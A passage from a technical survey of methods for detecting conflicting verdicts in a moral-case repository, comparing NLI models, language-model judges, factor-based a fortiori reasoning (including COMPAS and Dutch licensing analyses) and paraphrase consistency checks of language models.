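where ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are 1 if the NLI model and GPT-4o respectively find a contradiction and 0 if they do not, and p₁ and p₂ are their confidences. The system reports the pair if s is above 0.5. This looks like a subtle weighing of evidence, but it reduces to a simple rule. If the models agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, the more confident one wins. Suppose the NLI model finds a contradiction with confidence 0.95 and GPT-4o finds none with confidence 0.8. Then s is 0.95/1.75, or 0.54, and the system reports the pair. The rule treats the two confidences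 as comparable, which is doubtful, since one is a probability from a classifier and the other is a number that GPT-4o writes when asked for one.

Precision is the share of reported pairs that are real contradictions, and recall is the share of real contradictions that the method reports.

| Method | Precision, same document | Recall, same document | Precision, two documents | Recall, two documents |
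|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLI model alone | 37% | 82% | 16% | 67% |
| GPT-4o alone | 74% | 76% | 32% | 88% |
| Combined | 90% | 90% | 66% | 77% |

The two-document columns are closer to the situation in a case repository. They are based on 306 pairs, of which the percentages imply that 51 were real contradictions. The NLI model flagged about 212 pairs, of which 34 were real contradictions. GPT-4o flagged 141, of which 45 were real, and the combination flagged 59, of which 39 were real. A person checking the combined list would see 20 false alarms instead of GPT-4o's 96, but would miss six more contradictions.

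The recall figures are probably too high because the test set included only the planted contradictions and whatever at least one method had reported. An accidental contradiction that every method missed was not counted. Some of the missed contradictions were obvious. For example, the combined method missed one that human annotators saw between a document that required a vendor to return or destroy confidential papers when the contract ended and another that allowed the vendor to disclose confidential information from then on.

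*Privacy Washing* (2026) applies a similar sequence to companies' privacy policies, ending with a vote by three language models. It also finds that NLI alone reports many pairs that are in tension on a topic but don't contradict each other. The voting models dismissed some pairs that a human reviewer considered genuine contradictions.

### Two verdicts about two events

One cause of the NLI model's poor precision, which matters even more for moral cases, is that whether two sentences contradict each other can depend on whether they describe the same event. Bowman and colleagues give the example of "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" and "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean", which contradict each other if they are about the same boat but can both be true if they are about two. People who label such data have to adopt one reading throughout, and both readings cause problems. If they don't assume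 a single event, only broad general claims can ever contradict each other. If they do, even unrelated sentences count as a contradiction, such as one reporting that Ruth Bader Ginsburg joined the US Supreme Court and one about what the speaker ate for lunch.

The team assumed that both sentences describe a single event, which is natural when they caption the same photo. Later collections adopted the same assumption. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017), which describes the collection that LegalWiz's NLI model was trained on, reports that annotators applied such a convention about as consistently as the caption writers had. A model trained on these labels also learns to assume that the two sentences describe one event.

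Chen, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference*, tested what happens when two texts may not refer to the same thing. They paired factual claims with Wikipedia sentences, mostly from articles about something else. In one pair, the claim was that Wales has a large region rich in coal, and the Wikipedia sentence mentioned possible deposits of rare-earth elements in an unspecified place. An NLI model called this a contradiction. Of 1,143 such pairs, the team judged 66 to be real contradictions and 905 to be neutral. A model trained on five NLI collections found 92 per cent of the real contradictions, but only 16 per cent of those it reported were real. Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a Google language model from 2023, found 59 per cent of the real contradictions, and 37 per cent of those it reported were real.

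These pairs were harder than average because the team drew them from pairs that another NLI model had already labelled as entailment or contradiction. Still, the low precision seems to come from the training data. Chen and colleagues removed training examples whose two texts had few words in common, because they expected those labels to depend most on the assumption. Precision for contradictions then rose from 16 to 20 per cent, but recall fell to 85 per cent.

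A repository might contain the verdicts "Reading the messages was wrong" and "Reading the messages was acceptable". The two sentences contradict each other, but both verdicts may be right if one is about case 1, where the mother fears blackmail, and the other is about case 2, where the mother is merely curious.

NLI is still useful here despite the single-event assumption. The consistency test that Paulo restates also treats two similar cases as one, and an NLI model trained on the usual data does something close to this by default. It can detect whether two verdicts would be incompatible if the cases were the same. But a conflict also requires the cases to be alike in the respects that matter, and the model cannot establish that.

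### Verdicts alone, facts with verdicts, or rules

The results therefore depend heavily on which texts the model receives. The obvious choices are the verdicts alone, the facts followed by the verdict, or a rule of thumb extracted from each case. A rule of thumb is a one-sentence norm that states the reason behind a verdict. *SOCIAL CHEMISTRY 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) presents 292,000 of them, such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am", collected from crowd workers for 104,000 everyday situations.

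No published test appears to measure how well NLI models detect contradictions between moral verdicts or between rules of thumb. The closest work is *Detecting Logical Relation In Contract Clauses* (2021), which applies a network trained on the photo captions to pairs of contract clauses. The table below therefore shows predictions based on the labelling convention. Case 3 is the guardian who opens a girl's diary after hints of extortion, and case 4 rewords case 1 and gives the opposite verdict.

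| Pair | Verdicts alone | Facts with verdicts | Rules of thumb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2, a justified distinction | Contradiction (false alarm) | Contradiction (false alarm) | Neutral, if both rules include the motive |
| 1–3, a conflict if a diary is like a phone | Contradiction, if the verdicts don't name the diary or the phone | Probably contradiction, but for the wrong reason | Contradiction, if the rules cover private writing in general |
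| 1–4, a conflict | Contradiction (correct) | Contradiction (correct) | Contradiction, if both rules mention the blackmail |

Given only the verdicts, the model treats 1–2 exactly like 1–4. It is useful for sorting free-text verdicts into approvals and disapprovals, but only the similarity search compares the situations.

Adding the facts to the compared texts may produce more false reports of conflict. If cases 1 and 2 are read as describing the same event, "because a stranger may be blackmailing him" and "out of curiosity" also contradict each other. The difference in motive that justifies the two verdicts then raises the contradiction score. In the pair 1–3, the model may treat the difference between mother and guardian, or between boy and girl, as a contradiction. It would then also report two such cases with the *same* verdict.

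One way around this is to run the model separately on the facts and the verdicts, and report a pair only if the facts entail each other and the verdicts contradict. This should catch pair 1–4 and reject 1–2, but it will miss 1–3 because a story about a diary does not entail one about a phone. Requiring entailment in only one direction would be too weak. "A mother reads her son's messages because of blackmail" entails "A mother reads her son's messages", but the two could reasonably get different verdicts.

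Rules of thumb avoid the single-event problem because a rule covers all situations of a kind, so two rules can contradict each other. Case 1 might yield "It is okay to read your child's messages to protect him from a blackmailer", and case 4 might yield "It is wrong to read your child's messages, even if someone may be blackmailing him". These rules conflict regardless of which family each came from.

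It is difficult to decide how general the rule should be. Forbes and colleagues told their workers to avoid rules as narrow as one about sharing macaroni cheese with a younger brother. That is sensible for a catalogue of norms, but a short general rule easily omits the circumstance that decided the case. If the rule for case 2 is just "It is wrong to read your child's messages", it conflicts with the rule for case 1 and causes the same false alarm again.

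One verdict may also be an exception to the other rather than contradict it. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), which formalizes norms for artificial agents, describes how a conditional permission can override a prohibition. If reading the messages is generally forbidden but permitted when there are signs of blackmail, a mother who reads them because of such signs breaks no rule. NLI has no label for "exception", so someone has to decide whether each rule holds always or only by default.

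A single case can also produce rules that contradict each other. For "Punching a friend who stole from me", the examples from Forbes and colleagues include both "It is unacceptable to injure a person" and "It is OK to want to take revenge", which seem to conflict but are compatible on a close reading. The conflict is clearer in *The Moral Integrity Corpus* (2022), which lists "It is bad to use harmful substances" and "It's okay to try recreational drugs" for a chatbot reply about smoking marijuana to relax. Comparing all the rules from one case with all the rules from another would therefore find contradictions even where the verdicts agree.

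The comparison should use only the rule that decided each verdict. *Explainable Ethical Assessment on Human Behaviors by Generating Conflicting Social Norms* (Sun, Gao and colleagues, 2025) suggests a way to pick that rule. Its system generates one norm in favour of an action and one against, scores both, and follows the higher score. For a woman who stays silent about a crime, "It is bad to be a snitch" scored 0.955 and "It is good to speak up against crimes" scored 0.995. When the scores are this close, the choice of rule may be unstable.

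### Obliged, permitted, forbidden

Classifying verdicts as approving or disapproving is not enough when they state duties and permissions. Deontic logic, the formal theory of obligation, defines how duties and permissions relate. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) states that "not obliged to do it" is equivalent to "permitted not to do it", and "not permitted to do it" is equivalent to "obliged not to do it". These equivalences determine which verdicts on the same act are incompatible.

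| | Must do it | May do it | May leave it undone | Must not do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Must do it** | compatible | compatible | conflict | conflict |
| **May do it** | compatible | compatible | compatible | conflict |
| **May leave it undone** | conflict | compatible | compatible | compatible |
| **Must not do it** | conflict | conflict | compatible | compatible |

Two verdicts are impossible to obey together only when one uses "must" and the other "must not". If one verdict permits a mother to read the messages and another forbids it, she can obey both by not reading them. The verdicts still conflict, because permitting an act amounts to denying that it is forbidden.

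People often use "permitted" to mean "optional" (free to do or not do), and in that sense it conflicts with "obliged". Legal theorists also disagree about when permissions and obligations conflict. *Classifying Norm Conflicts using Learned Semantic Representations* (Aires, Granada and colleagues, 2019) cites Vranes, who sees a conflict between an obligation to act and a permission *not* to act, and Sadat-Akhavi, who counts any act that is both permitted and obligatory as a conflict. A repository needs a clear definition of "acceptable" before software compares its labels.

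Aires and colleagues used this theory to sort conflicts between contract clauses into four types. In the simplest, two clauses differ only in the modal verb, such as "may" and "shall not". In the second, the clauses impose opposed duties and are worded differently throughout. In the third, the clauses share a modal verb but have incompatible content, such as delivery by 1 May and delivery by 12 June. In the fourth, a condition in one clause undercuts the other. For example, one clause requires a facility to meet all legal standards, while another requires this only if the parties have agreed on it beforehand.

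Comparing labels would miss conflicts of the third type in a moral repository. "She must tell the boy's father" and "She must keep it from the boy's father" are both obligations, but nobody can fulfil both. Sadat-Akhavi describes an even less visible kind of conflict, in which one norm forbids a precondition of another. For example, one norm might require ships to help anyone in danger in a certain area, while another forbids them to enter it. These norms contain no opposed words, so the reader has to know that helping requires entering the area.

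The 2019 method is now mainly of historical interest. Its data contained 228 conflicting pairs of clauses and 11,329 pairs without a conflict. Some of the conflicting pairs came from older examples, and volunteers created the rest by editing copies of real clauses. The program averaged word vectors into an embedding for each clause, joined the two embeddings end to end and trained a standard classifier on the result. It sorted pairs into the four types of conflict or "no conflict" with 70 per cent accuracy, against 63 per cent for an earlier neural network. Half of the pairs in that test had no conflict. False alarms would make up a much larger share of the reported conflicts in a real contract, where nearly all pairs have none.

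### Language models as judges

One can ask a general language model whether two texts conflict, without training it specially for this task. How well this works depends greatly on the model.

Small open models can fail completely at detecting contradictions. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) tested 18 models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters on logical relations. Seven never detected a contradiction, five detected fewer than 1 per cent, and only two detected at least half. One small Llama model was almost perfect at chains such as "A is before B, B is before C", yet scored zero on every type of problem whose answer was "contradiction". Size alone may not help. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), two instruction-tuned models with 24 and 27 billion parameters scored 0.3 per cent and zero at detecting an inconsistency in a chain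 of statements, apparently because they kept completing the chain. These puzzles are far from moral prose, but the results are a good reason to test a cheap model on pairs with a known contradiction before using it as a judge.

Larger models from 2024 missed many contradictions but were usually right when they reported one. Gokul, Tenneti and Nakkiran (2025), in *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems*, planted contradictions in sets of encyclopedia passages and asked several models whether a set contained any. The best model, Claude 3 Sonnet told to think step by step, was right in 95 per cent of the cases where it reported a contradiction, but it found only 57 per cent of the contradictions. It found 83 per cent of those between two documents and 45 per cent of those inside a single document. For Llama 3.3 70B with a plain question, the figures were 89 and 33 per cent.

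LegalWiz found the opposite, that contradictions between documents were harder to detect than those within one document. The difference in test materials probably explains this. In the encyclopedia test, the two documents often named the same subject, and the second denied the first almost word for word. In the legal test, a judge first had to work out whether two sentences were about the same duty, which is much closer to comparing two moral cases.

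Gokul and colleagues also tested contradictions that need three documents. In one example, a family always takes its winter holiday in the tropics according to one document, skis every winter according to another, and takes one holiday a year according to a third. These contradictions were harder for the models to detect than those between two documents, and human annotators spotted only 17 of 40. A repository could likewise contain two verdicts that are compatible until a third case rules out the distinction between them, and checking verdicts only in pairs would miss the conflict.

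Newer models find more contradictions. In *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025), Gemini 2.5 caught over 90 per cent of the discrepancies planted in contracts, but with many false alarms. On legal inconsistencies, one of the types planted, its F1 score (an average of precision and recall that is pulled towards the lower of the two) was 64 per cent on one set of contracts and 52 per cent on another. With recall above 90 per cent, an F1 score of 64 per cent implies that about half of its reports were wrong. *ConflictScore* (2026) reports much better results for GPT-5.4-mini on conflicting factual evidence, with 97 per cent precision and 90 per cent recall overall, though recall ranged from 82 to 97 per cent across five datasets.

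A bare "yes" from such a judge is still of limited use to a maintainer, who needs to know which statements conflict. In *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ask the model to name the inconsistent sentences, delete them, and ask again until it finds no more. A final call then removes weak findings. This produced better evidence than other ways of prompting, but no method was clearly best at deciding whether a document was inconsistent at all.

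These tests all check whether statements can be true together, which is the wrong criterion for moral verdicts. GPT-4o's instructions in LegalWiz include "Could both be true in the same context?" A model that takes this literally could answer that cases 1 and 4 don't contradict each other because they involve different mothers. A model that assumes a single event would report both that pair and cases 1 and 2. It would be better to tell the model that the cases are separate and ask which difference between them, if any, could justify the different verdicts. The model can name the motive for cases 1 and 2, but should find no such difference between cases 1 and 4.

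## Finding conflicts by comparing the reasons recorded for each case

Embedding models and contradiction detectors compare wording, so they cannot distinguish an extra detail that justifies a different verdict from one that makes a different verdict harder to defend. An alternative is to record the reasons for and against the act in each case and compare those. Researchers in artificial intelligence and law developed this method to model how precedents bind courts. It requires no similarity score and can find conflicts between cases that are not very similar. If a mother may read her son's messages because a stranger seems to be blackmailing him, she may surely read them if his life is also in danger. Lawyers call this an *a fortiori* argument, from the Latin for "with stronger reason".

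### Factors and the a fortiori rule

A factor is a fact that a case either has or lacks, and that favours one of two outcomes. Van Woerkom (2025), in *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning*, a doctoral thesis, traces the idea to HYPO, a program from the 1980s that built arguments for both sides of disputes over trade secrets. The philosopher John Horty later used factors to state exactly when an earlier decision settles a new case. In Horty's "result model", a case is a pair (X, Y). For a moral repository, X can be the set of factors that favour "acceptable" and Y the set that favour "wrong". The rule is then:

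> If (X, Y) has the verdict "acceptable", so must every case (X′, Y′) with X ⊆ X′ and Y′ ⊆ Y.

The sign ⊆ means "is contained in". The new case must have every reason for "acceptable" that the old one had, and no reason for "wrong" that the old one lacked. The same rule holds for "wrong", with the two kinds of reasons swapped. When a stored case settles another case's verdict in this way, it *forces* that verdict. A case is inconsistent with the repository (a "case base" in this literature) if some stored case forces the opposite verdict on it. A repository is inconsistent if it contains at least one such case.

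Here are the six family cases with their factors.

| Case | Reasons for "acceptable" | Reasons for "wrong" | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | signs of blackmail | private writing | acceptable |
| 2 | none | private writing, idle curiosity | wrong |
| 3 | signs of blackmail | private writing | wrong |
| 4 | signs of blackmail | private writing | wrong |
| 5 | signs of blackmail, threat to life | private writing | wrong |
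| 6 | the son's request | private writing, idle curiosity | wrong |

Case 5 has case 1's reason for "acceptable" plus another, the threat to life, and it has no new reason for "wrong". Case 1 therefore forces "acceptable" on case 5, but case 5's verdict is "wrong", so the two conflict. Case 5 also forces "wrong" on case 1, because if reading the messages is wrong even with a threat to life, it must be wrong without one. Conflicts like this are always mutual, so a set of cases never contains just one inconsistent case.

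The rule also handles the pairs that were a problem for the other methods. It doesn't report cases 1 and 2, because case 2 has no blackmail. It reports cases 1 and 4, whose factors are identical, and cases 1 and 3, although one story is about a phone and the other about a diary. That last result depends on which reasons someone chose to list in the table. If they had listed "diary" as a further reason for "wrong", case 1 would no longer constrain the verdict in case 3.

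Similarity scores are poorly suited to finding conflicts like the one between cases 1 and 5. Each reason added to case 5 makes the verdict "wrong" harder to defend, but it also makes the description less similar to that of case 1, so the worst conflicts of this kind may get the lowest scores.

Two conflicting stored cases can also require opposite verdicts in a new case. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2025) gives an example about trade secrets. Two factors favour the plaintiff, who owns the secret: the plaintiff took security measures, and the defendant used deception. Two favour the defendant: anyone could reverse-engineer the product, and the plaintiff had told outsiders the secret. The plaintiff wins the first case with only the security measures, against both of the defendant's factors. The plaintiff loses the second case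 with both favourable factors, against only the reverse-engineering. A third case with all four factors must then go to the plaintiff because of the first case and to the defendant because of the second. *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning* (Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues, 2024) proves in general that a repository is inconsistent exactly when it forces both verdicts on some possible case.

Comparing two short lists also takes a computer almost no time, so it can check every pair without first selecting candidates by embedding, a step that could miss conflicts. The article shows how to reduce the work further. A case whose verdict another case already forces adds nothing as a precedent, so the software only needs to compare each case with those whose verdicts aren't forced, which the team calls landmarks. One collection of 5,873 cases had just 88 landmarks.

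### Graded reasons and the COMPAS risk scores

Many reasons come in degrees. A *dimension* is a feature, such as a person's age or number of earlier offences, whose values are ordered by how strongly they favour an outcome. One case is at least as strong as another for an outcome if it favours that outcome at least as much on every dimension. Verdicts can also be graded, and earlier cases then set a lower and an upper limit on the verdict instead of a single answer.

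In *A Case-Based-Reasoning Analysis of the COMPAS Dataset*, van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2024) used this version to check COMPAS, a commercial program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. They illustrated it with an example of three people.

| Person | Age | Earlier offences | Sex | Risk score (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 30 | 1 | female | 5 |
| Y | 20 | 4 | male | 8 |
| Z | 25 | 2 | female | ? |

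In this model, youth, earlier offences and being male all point to a higher risk. Z is younger than X and has more earlier offences, so Z's score must be at least 5. Z is older than Y, has fewer offences and is not male, so the score can be at most 8. Any score from 5 to 8 is consistent, and the rule doesn't determine which one to assign.

The real data come from Broward County, Florida, where the news organization ProPublica obtained COMPAS scores from 2013 and 2014. The team used 11,671 rows and five features: age at assessment, age at first arrest, sex, number of earlier offences, and whether the person had a partner. They tested separate scores for the risk of missing a court date, reoffending, and reoffending violently. Each score comes as a raw number, a decile from 1 to 10 that ranks the person against a reference population, and a label of "low", "medium" or "high". The team set the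 features' directions in three ways, by hand and by two statistical methods, and the combinations gave 27 consistency percentages.

All 27 consistency figures were very low. At most 1 per cent of cases were consistent on the raw scores, 2 per cent on the deciles and 14 per cent on the three-word labels. A case counts as inconsistent if it conflicts with even one of the 11,670 others, so a few odd scores can make thousands of cases inconsistent. The low figures therefore don't mean that nearly all pairs conflict.

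Van Woerkom and colleagues attribute the result mainly to missing dimensions. Suppose Z gets a score of 4, below the lower limit that X sets. COMPAS also uses a measure of drug problems, which ProPublica's data lack. If X has 8 on that measure and Z has 4, Z is not at least as risky as X on every dimension, so the conflict disappears. A moral repository would produce the same false alarm whenever a judge relied on a fact that nobody recorded, for example that the son had agreed months earlier to let his mother check his phone.

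### Two theorems and a corrected diagnosis

The thesis adds a theorem that makes this diagnosis more precise. The developers of COMPAS say that regression models produce its risk scores. Such a model computes

> score = m(β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₙxₙ)

where the x's are a person's features, the β's are fixed weights, and m is a function that always moves in one direction, say upwards. If one person is at least as risky as another on every feature, each term βᵢxᵢ is at least as large, so the sum is too, and so is the score. No two outputs can conflict. In the same way, a moral judge who gives each reason a fixed weight and adds them up would never produce an a fortiori conflict, whatever the weights.

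The theorem assumes that the check includes every feature the model uses and has the right direction for each. A consistency near zero therefore means that features are missing, that some directions are wrong, or that the program is not a model of this type. Van Woerkom thinks missing features are the most likely explanation, which is plausible but not proved. The thesis repeats the test on a fuller dataset, with nine of the features used for the general reoffending score and thirteen of those used for the violent one, and the raw scores are still 0 per cent consistent. Other researchers have argued that COMPAS uses age in a more complicated way than a weighted sum would, but the company disputes this.

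The team then checked an output whose main inputs they did have. COMPAS recommends a supervision level from 1 to 4, based mainly on its own risk scores. With the directions set by hand, 84 per cent of about 12,000 recommendations were consistent when the inputs were raw scores, 100 per cent with deciles and 72 per cent with the three-word labels. (The thesis revises the first figure to 81 per cent.)

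The rise in consistency from 84 to 100 per cent should have been impossible, because the second theorem in the thesis is that coarser inputs can lower consistency but never raise it. If one person's raw scores are all at least as high as another's, their deciles should be too. Rounding to deciles should therefore preserve every comparison that the raw scores allow, and it creates ties that allow more.

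One defendant had lower raw scores than another on all three scales but got supervision level 4, while the other got level 3. On the general reoffending scale, the first defendant's raw score of 0.11 became decile 8, while the second's higher score of 0.14 became decile 7. According to the thesis, COMPAS apparently used several reference populations, so the same raw score can rank higher in one than in another. This corrects the team's 2024 description of the mismatch as a conversion error.

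To reconstruct these populations, van Woerkom linked every two assessments whose conversions contradicted each other, then sorted the assessments into as few groups as possible while keeping linked assessments apart. The general reoffending score needed three groups and the violent one needed only one, which fits the earlier finding that the violent score's conversions were perfectly consistent. Some groups were over 99.5 per cent male, although the sorting algorithm had no information about sex. The conflicts were thus false alarms caused by another missing feature, the reference population, but they led to a discovery about data that many researchers had already analysed.

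### Outcomes, rules and human decisions

The journal article applies the check to other datasets, using one of two statistical methods to set the directions. The first computes each feature's correlation with the outcome separately, and the second, logistic regression, estimates the effects of all the features together.

| Dataset | Cases | Consistent, correlation | Consistent, regression |
|---|---|---|---|
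| Customers leaving a phone company | 7,010 | 59.2% | 95.6% |
| University admissions | 500 | 80.2% | 91.2% |
| Whether Florida defendants reoffended | 5,873 | 8.1% | 8.1% |
| The same people, labelled by a short rule | 907 | 100% | 100% |
| Dutch tort law | 1,024 | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| Fictional welfare benefit | 99,988 | 71.1% | 48.5% |

The third row uses the Florida data but not the COMPAS scores. Its labels record whether people reoffended within two years, so there is no reason to expect them to follow precedent. For the fourth row, the team kept only age and earlier offences, removed duplicates and relabelled everyone by a sensible rule (for example, anyone with more than three earlier offences is a risk). Consistency rose to 100 per cent, so the check can separate labels that follow a policy from labels that record what happened.

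Much of the inconsistency in the third row comes from two people, a 23-year-old man with 11 earlier offences who did not reoffend and a 49-year-old woman with no earlier offences who did. The man's case contradicts 1,765 others and the woman's contradicts 2,296, which together make up three quarters of all the inconsistent cases. It makes sense for a maintainer to start with the cases that appear in the most conflicts, though these are not necessarily the mistaken ones. Among the six family cases, for example, case 1 is in every conflict, but its verdict is probably the easiest to defend.

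The closest test to a moral repository used medical experts' decisions. In *An Application of Case-Based reasoning to Decision-Making in Dutch Administrative Law*, Nouwens, Borg and Prakken studied 30,584 decisions by the Dutch driving-licence authority on whether applicants were fit to drive. They set aside 14,741 because these contained free text, which has no natural order, and described the remaining 15,843 using 123 dimensions, such as eyesight. Only 54.5 per cent of the remaining decisions were consistent, so about 7,200 conflicted with at least one other. Some conflicts arose because experts decided differently from one another, and others because dimensions had been given directions that the authority's experts later judged wrong. Nouwens and colleagues did not count each kind. Staff at the authority particularly liked that the tool made them aware of possible inconsistencies.

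### Earlier systems for privacy and moral cases

Courts usually also state which facts their decision rests on, and a conflict check can use this. Backes, Bendun and colleagues (2015), in *PriCL*, represent a privacy case as a tree of arguments, with the conditions the judge relied on at the bottom and the decision at the top. Two cases conflict if three things hold:

1. The conditions behind both decisions could be true together, given general knowledge about the world.
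2. The conclusions drawn in the two cases contradict each other.
3. The court in one case had to agree with the other decision, for instance because a higher court made it.

The third condition depends on the legal system, and Backes and colleagues allow courts of the same rank to contradict each other. A repository without ranked courts could require every case to agree with all earlier ones.

PriCL finds some conflicts that Horty's rule does not. Suppose one verdict rests on the principle that parents may read a child's messages if someone may be blackmailing the child, and another on the principle that nobody may read the messages of a child who has asked for privacy. Horty's rule finds no conflict because neither case requires a particular verdict in the other. But both principles could apply to the same child, and they would then lead to opposite verdicts, so PriCL reports a conflict.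 This could be a false alarm. The judges may have meant their principles to hold only when no stronger reason opposes them, and both may agree that blackmail outweighs a request for privacy.

Truth-Teller, which Kevin Ashley and Bruce McLaren built in the 1990s, compared pairs of dilemmas about whether to tell the truth. A person first entered the reasons for and against telling it in each case. The program then matched the reasons and wrote a short comparison of what the cases shared and where they differed. Someone checking whether two similar cases justify different verdicts needs this kind of comparison, though Truth-Teller did not detect conflicts itself.

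In *GenEth*, Anderson and Anderson describe a program that derives ethical principles through a dialogue with ethicists. For each dilemma, the ethicists state how far each possible action satisfies or violates certain duties, and which action is right. The program then searches for a principle that fits all the cases. The 2018 article on *GenEth* recommends using dilemmas where ethicists agree on both the relevant features and the right action, which should keep most contradictions out. If two cases had identical duties at stake but opposite right actions, no principle based on those duties could fit both. Someone would have to change one of the answers or add a feature that distinguishes the cases.

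### Choosing the features

All of these systems depend on people to choose the features and set their directions, and those choices can change the results drastically. When van Woerkom and colleagues used linear regression to set the directions for the COMPAS supervision levels, consistency fell from 100 to 22 per cent on the deciles and from 72 per cent to zero on the three-word labels, even though the recommendations were the same.

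A statistical method can also count a feature as a reason when it should not be one. With race included as a feature, the journal article's correlation method ranked white defendants as the least likely to reoffend, well below Asian defendants, although 40 per cent of the white defendants and 28 per cent of the Asian defendants had reoffended. The ranking was wrong because Asian defendants made up only 0.4 per cent of the data, which kept their correlation close to zero. But even a correct ranking would have led the software to treat race as grounds for a higher or lower risk score. In a moral repository, directions learned from the stored verdicts will also reproduce any prejudice that those verdicts share.

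The best reply is that every method involves such choices, and here they are at least visible. An embedding model treats some differences as more important than others, but nobody can see which ones by inspecting it. People can dispute a list of factors line by line, and deciding which verdict a factor favours is much easier than giving it an exact weight. Most people would agree that a threat to the son's life favours reading his messages, even if they disagree about how much. Some repositories also have a list to start from, such as the key dimensions that Feng and colleagues' legal experts identified, although each dimension would still need a direction.

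Visibility does not prevent abuse, though. Adding a feature can remove conflicts but never create one, because it gives the cases one more respect in which they must be comparable. If every case had a unique factor favouring its verdict, the repository would be consistent but useless. This is the problem of Marmor's prejudiced judge, who can nearly always find some difference between cases. Someone other than the person defending a verdict should therefore decide whether a proposed feature is relevant.

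### Pairs that cannot be compared

Often each of two cases is stronger than the other in some respect, so neither forces a verdict on the other. This becomes more common as the number of features grows. If d features are unrelated and never tie, the chance that one of two random cases is at least as strong on all of them is 2 × (1/2)ᵈ, which is 6 per cent for five features and 0.2 per cent for ten. Real features overlap and often tie, so the true chance is usually higher. In the Dutch study, stored decisions forced a single verdict on 2,926 of 7,630 test cases, or 38 per cent. Another 2,657 cases contained free text, and for the remaining 2,047 the stored decisions forced either no verdict or both.

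The rule has no weights, so a trivial reason blocks a comparison just as a serious one does. Suppose that in case 5 the son had also changed his password that morning, which counts slightly against reading his messages. Case 1 would then no longer force a verdict on case 5, and the check would miss a conflict that almost anyone would recognize.

In other cases the program should report nothing. Whether a stronger reason on one side makes up for a stronger reason on the other is a moral question, and building an answer into the program would add a new moral judgment instead of checking whether other people's judgments are consistent.

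Horty's second model, the "reason model", can compare more cases without inventing weights, because it uses the reason the judge gave for each verdict. Suppose the mother in case 1 had also warned her son beforehand, but the judge gave only the blackmail as the reason for the verdict. A later case involves blackmail but no warning. The result model doesn't constrain the verdict in the later case, because that case has fewer reasons for "acceptable". In the reason model, the first verdict established that blackmail outweighs the privacy of the messages, so the later case must also be judged "acceptable". The reason model therefore requires each stored verdict to include its reason as well as its label.

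Another option is to use similarity for whatever the rule leaves open. Nouwens and colleagues used this to predict the experts' decisions and got 91.2 per cent right, slightly below the 91.8 per cent for similarity alone. They blamed the disappointing result mainly on inconsistent precedents, which had forced wrong verdicts. Such precedents are less of a drawback in a search for conflicts, because the aim is to find them.

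### Reasons that change sides

The most serious objection is that a feature may count for an act in one case and against it in another. In an example that Van Woerkom and colleagues borrow, rain and heat may each be a reason not to go jogging, but together they may be a reason to go. The same can happen with moral reasons. A son's secrecy about his messages is normally a reason not to read them, but if there are signs of blackmail, it may be a further reason for concern.

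One such feature can badly distort the check's results, as it did in the welfare data. These data concern a fictional benefit that helps pensioners visit a spouse in hospital. The hospital must be less than 50 units away if the spouse is an in-patient, and at least 50 units away if the spouse is an out-patient, so distance has no fixed direction. A formula assigned every label, so the data contained no lapses of judgment, but the check still reported between 29 and 52 per cent of the cases as inconsistent. In a smaller version with only age, sex, type of patient and distance, every person who qualified for the benefit was in a conflict.

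When the team removed distance, type of patient and sex, and relabelled the data by the conditions that remained, consistency was 100 per cent. Dropping features is too drastic for moral cases, where it might discard what decided the verdict, so it would be better to combine them. For example, "the right distance for this type of patient" always favours paying the benefit, and "secrecy with signs of blackmail" can be a separate factor from ordinary secrecy. But someone has to notice the interaction first, and a cluster of reported conflicts that all involve the same feature is a good place to look.

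## Testing whether a language model judges equivalent scenarios alike

The methods described so far start from two stored cases and try to establish whether they are alike. A paired-scenario check reverses the order. A tester takes one scenario, writes a second version that differs only in ways that should not matter, such as the wording, and asks a language model to judge both. Because the two versions are alike by design, the check needs no similarity score and no list of factors. If the verdicts differ, the likely culprit is the judge. (Other checks use pairs that call for different verdicts, to see whether a model notices a fact that does matter.)

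### What the check offers a repository

A language model can write the verdicts for a repository or apply stored verdicts to new situations, as GPT-4 Turbo did in the Case Law Grounding experiments. If its judgments depend on wording, it will write conflicting verdicts and apply sound precedents inconsistently. It makes sense to test the model before using it for either task.

The check can also show what caused a conflict found by another method. Suppose a model supplied the verdicts on cases 1 and 4, the two descriptions of a mother who reads her son's messages because a stranger may be blackmailing him, in one run each. A maintainer can run the model ten more times on each text. If both cases come back "acceptable" in about six runs out of ten, the model has no settled verdict and the stored conflict arose by chance. A model that answers "acceptable" 60 per cent of the time will give different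 verdicts in 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48 per cent of pairs of runs on the same text. If case 1 is "acceptable" all ten times and case 4 is "wrong" all ten times, the difference in wording caused the conflict. If nearly every run on both cases returns "acceptable", the stored "wrong" was a rare slip.

This only works for verdicts that came from the model. If people supplied them, the maintainer would have to ask the same people again, and people's verdicts are unstable too.

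### Consistency without known answers

Testers usually measure a model's accuracy against an answer key, which moral questions lack. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, describe a way to find mistakes without one. Their general rule is:

> If P(x₁, x₂, …) holds, then Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …) must hold.

Here the x's are inputs, f is the model, P is a relation between the inputs, and Q is a relation that the correct answers must have whenever P holds. In a paraphrase check, P means that two texts describe the same situation, and Q means that they get the same answer. If the model's answers differ, at least one is wrong, but the check does not show which.

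Chess is the clearest example because its rules guarantee that some positions are equivalent. Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns or castling rights does not change who should win. Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any human, rates positions from −1 (loss) to 1 (win). Its ratings of a board and its rotated or mirrored version differed by more than 0.25 in 0.6 per cent of 200,000 such positions.

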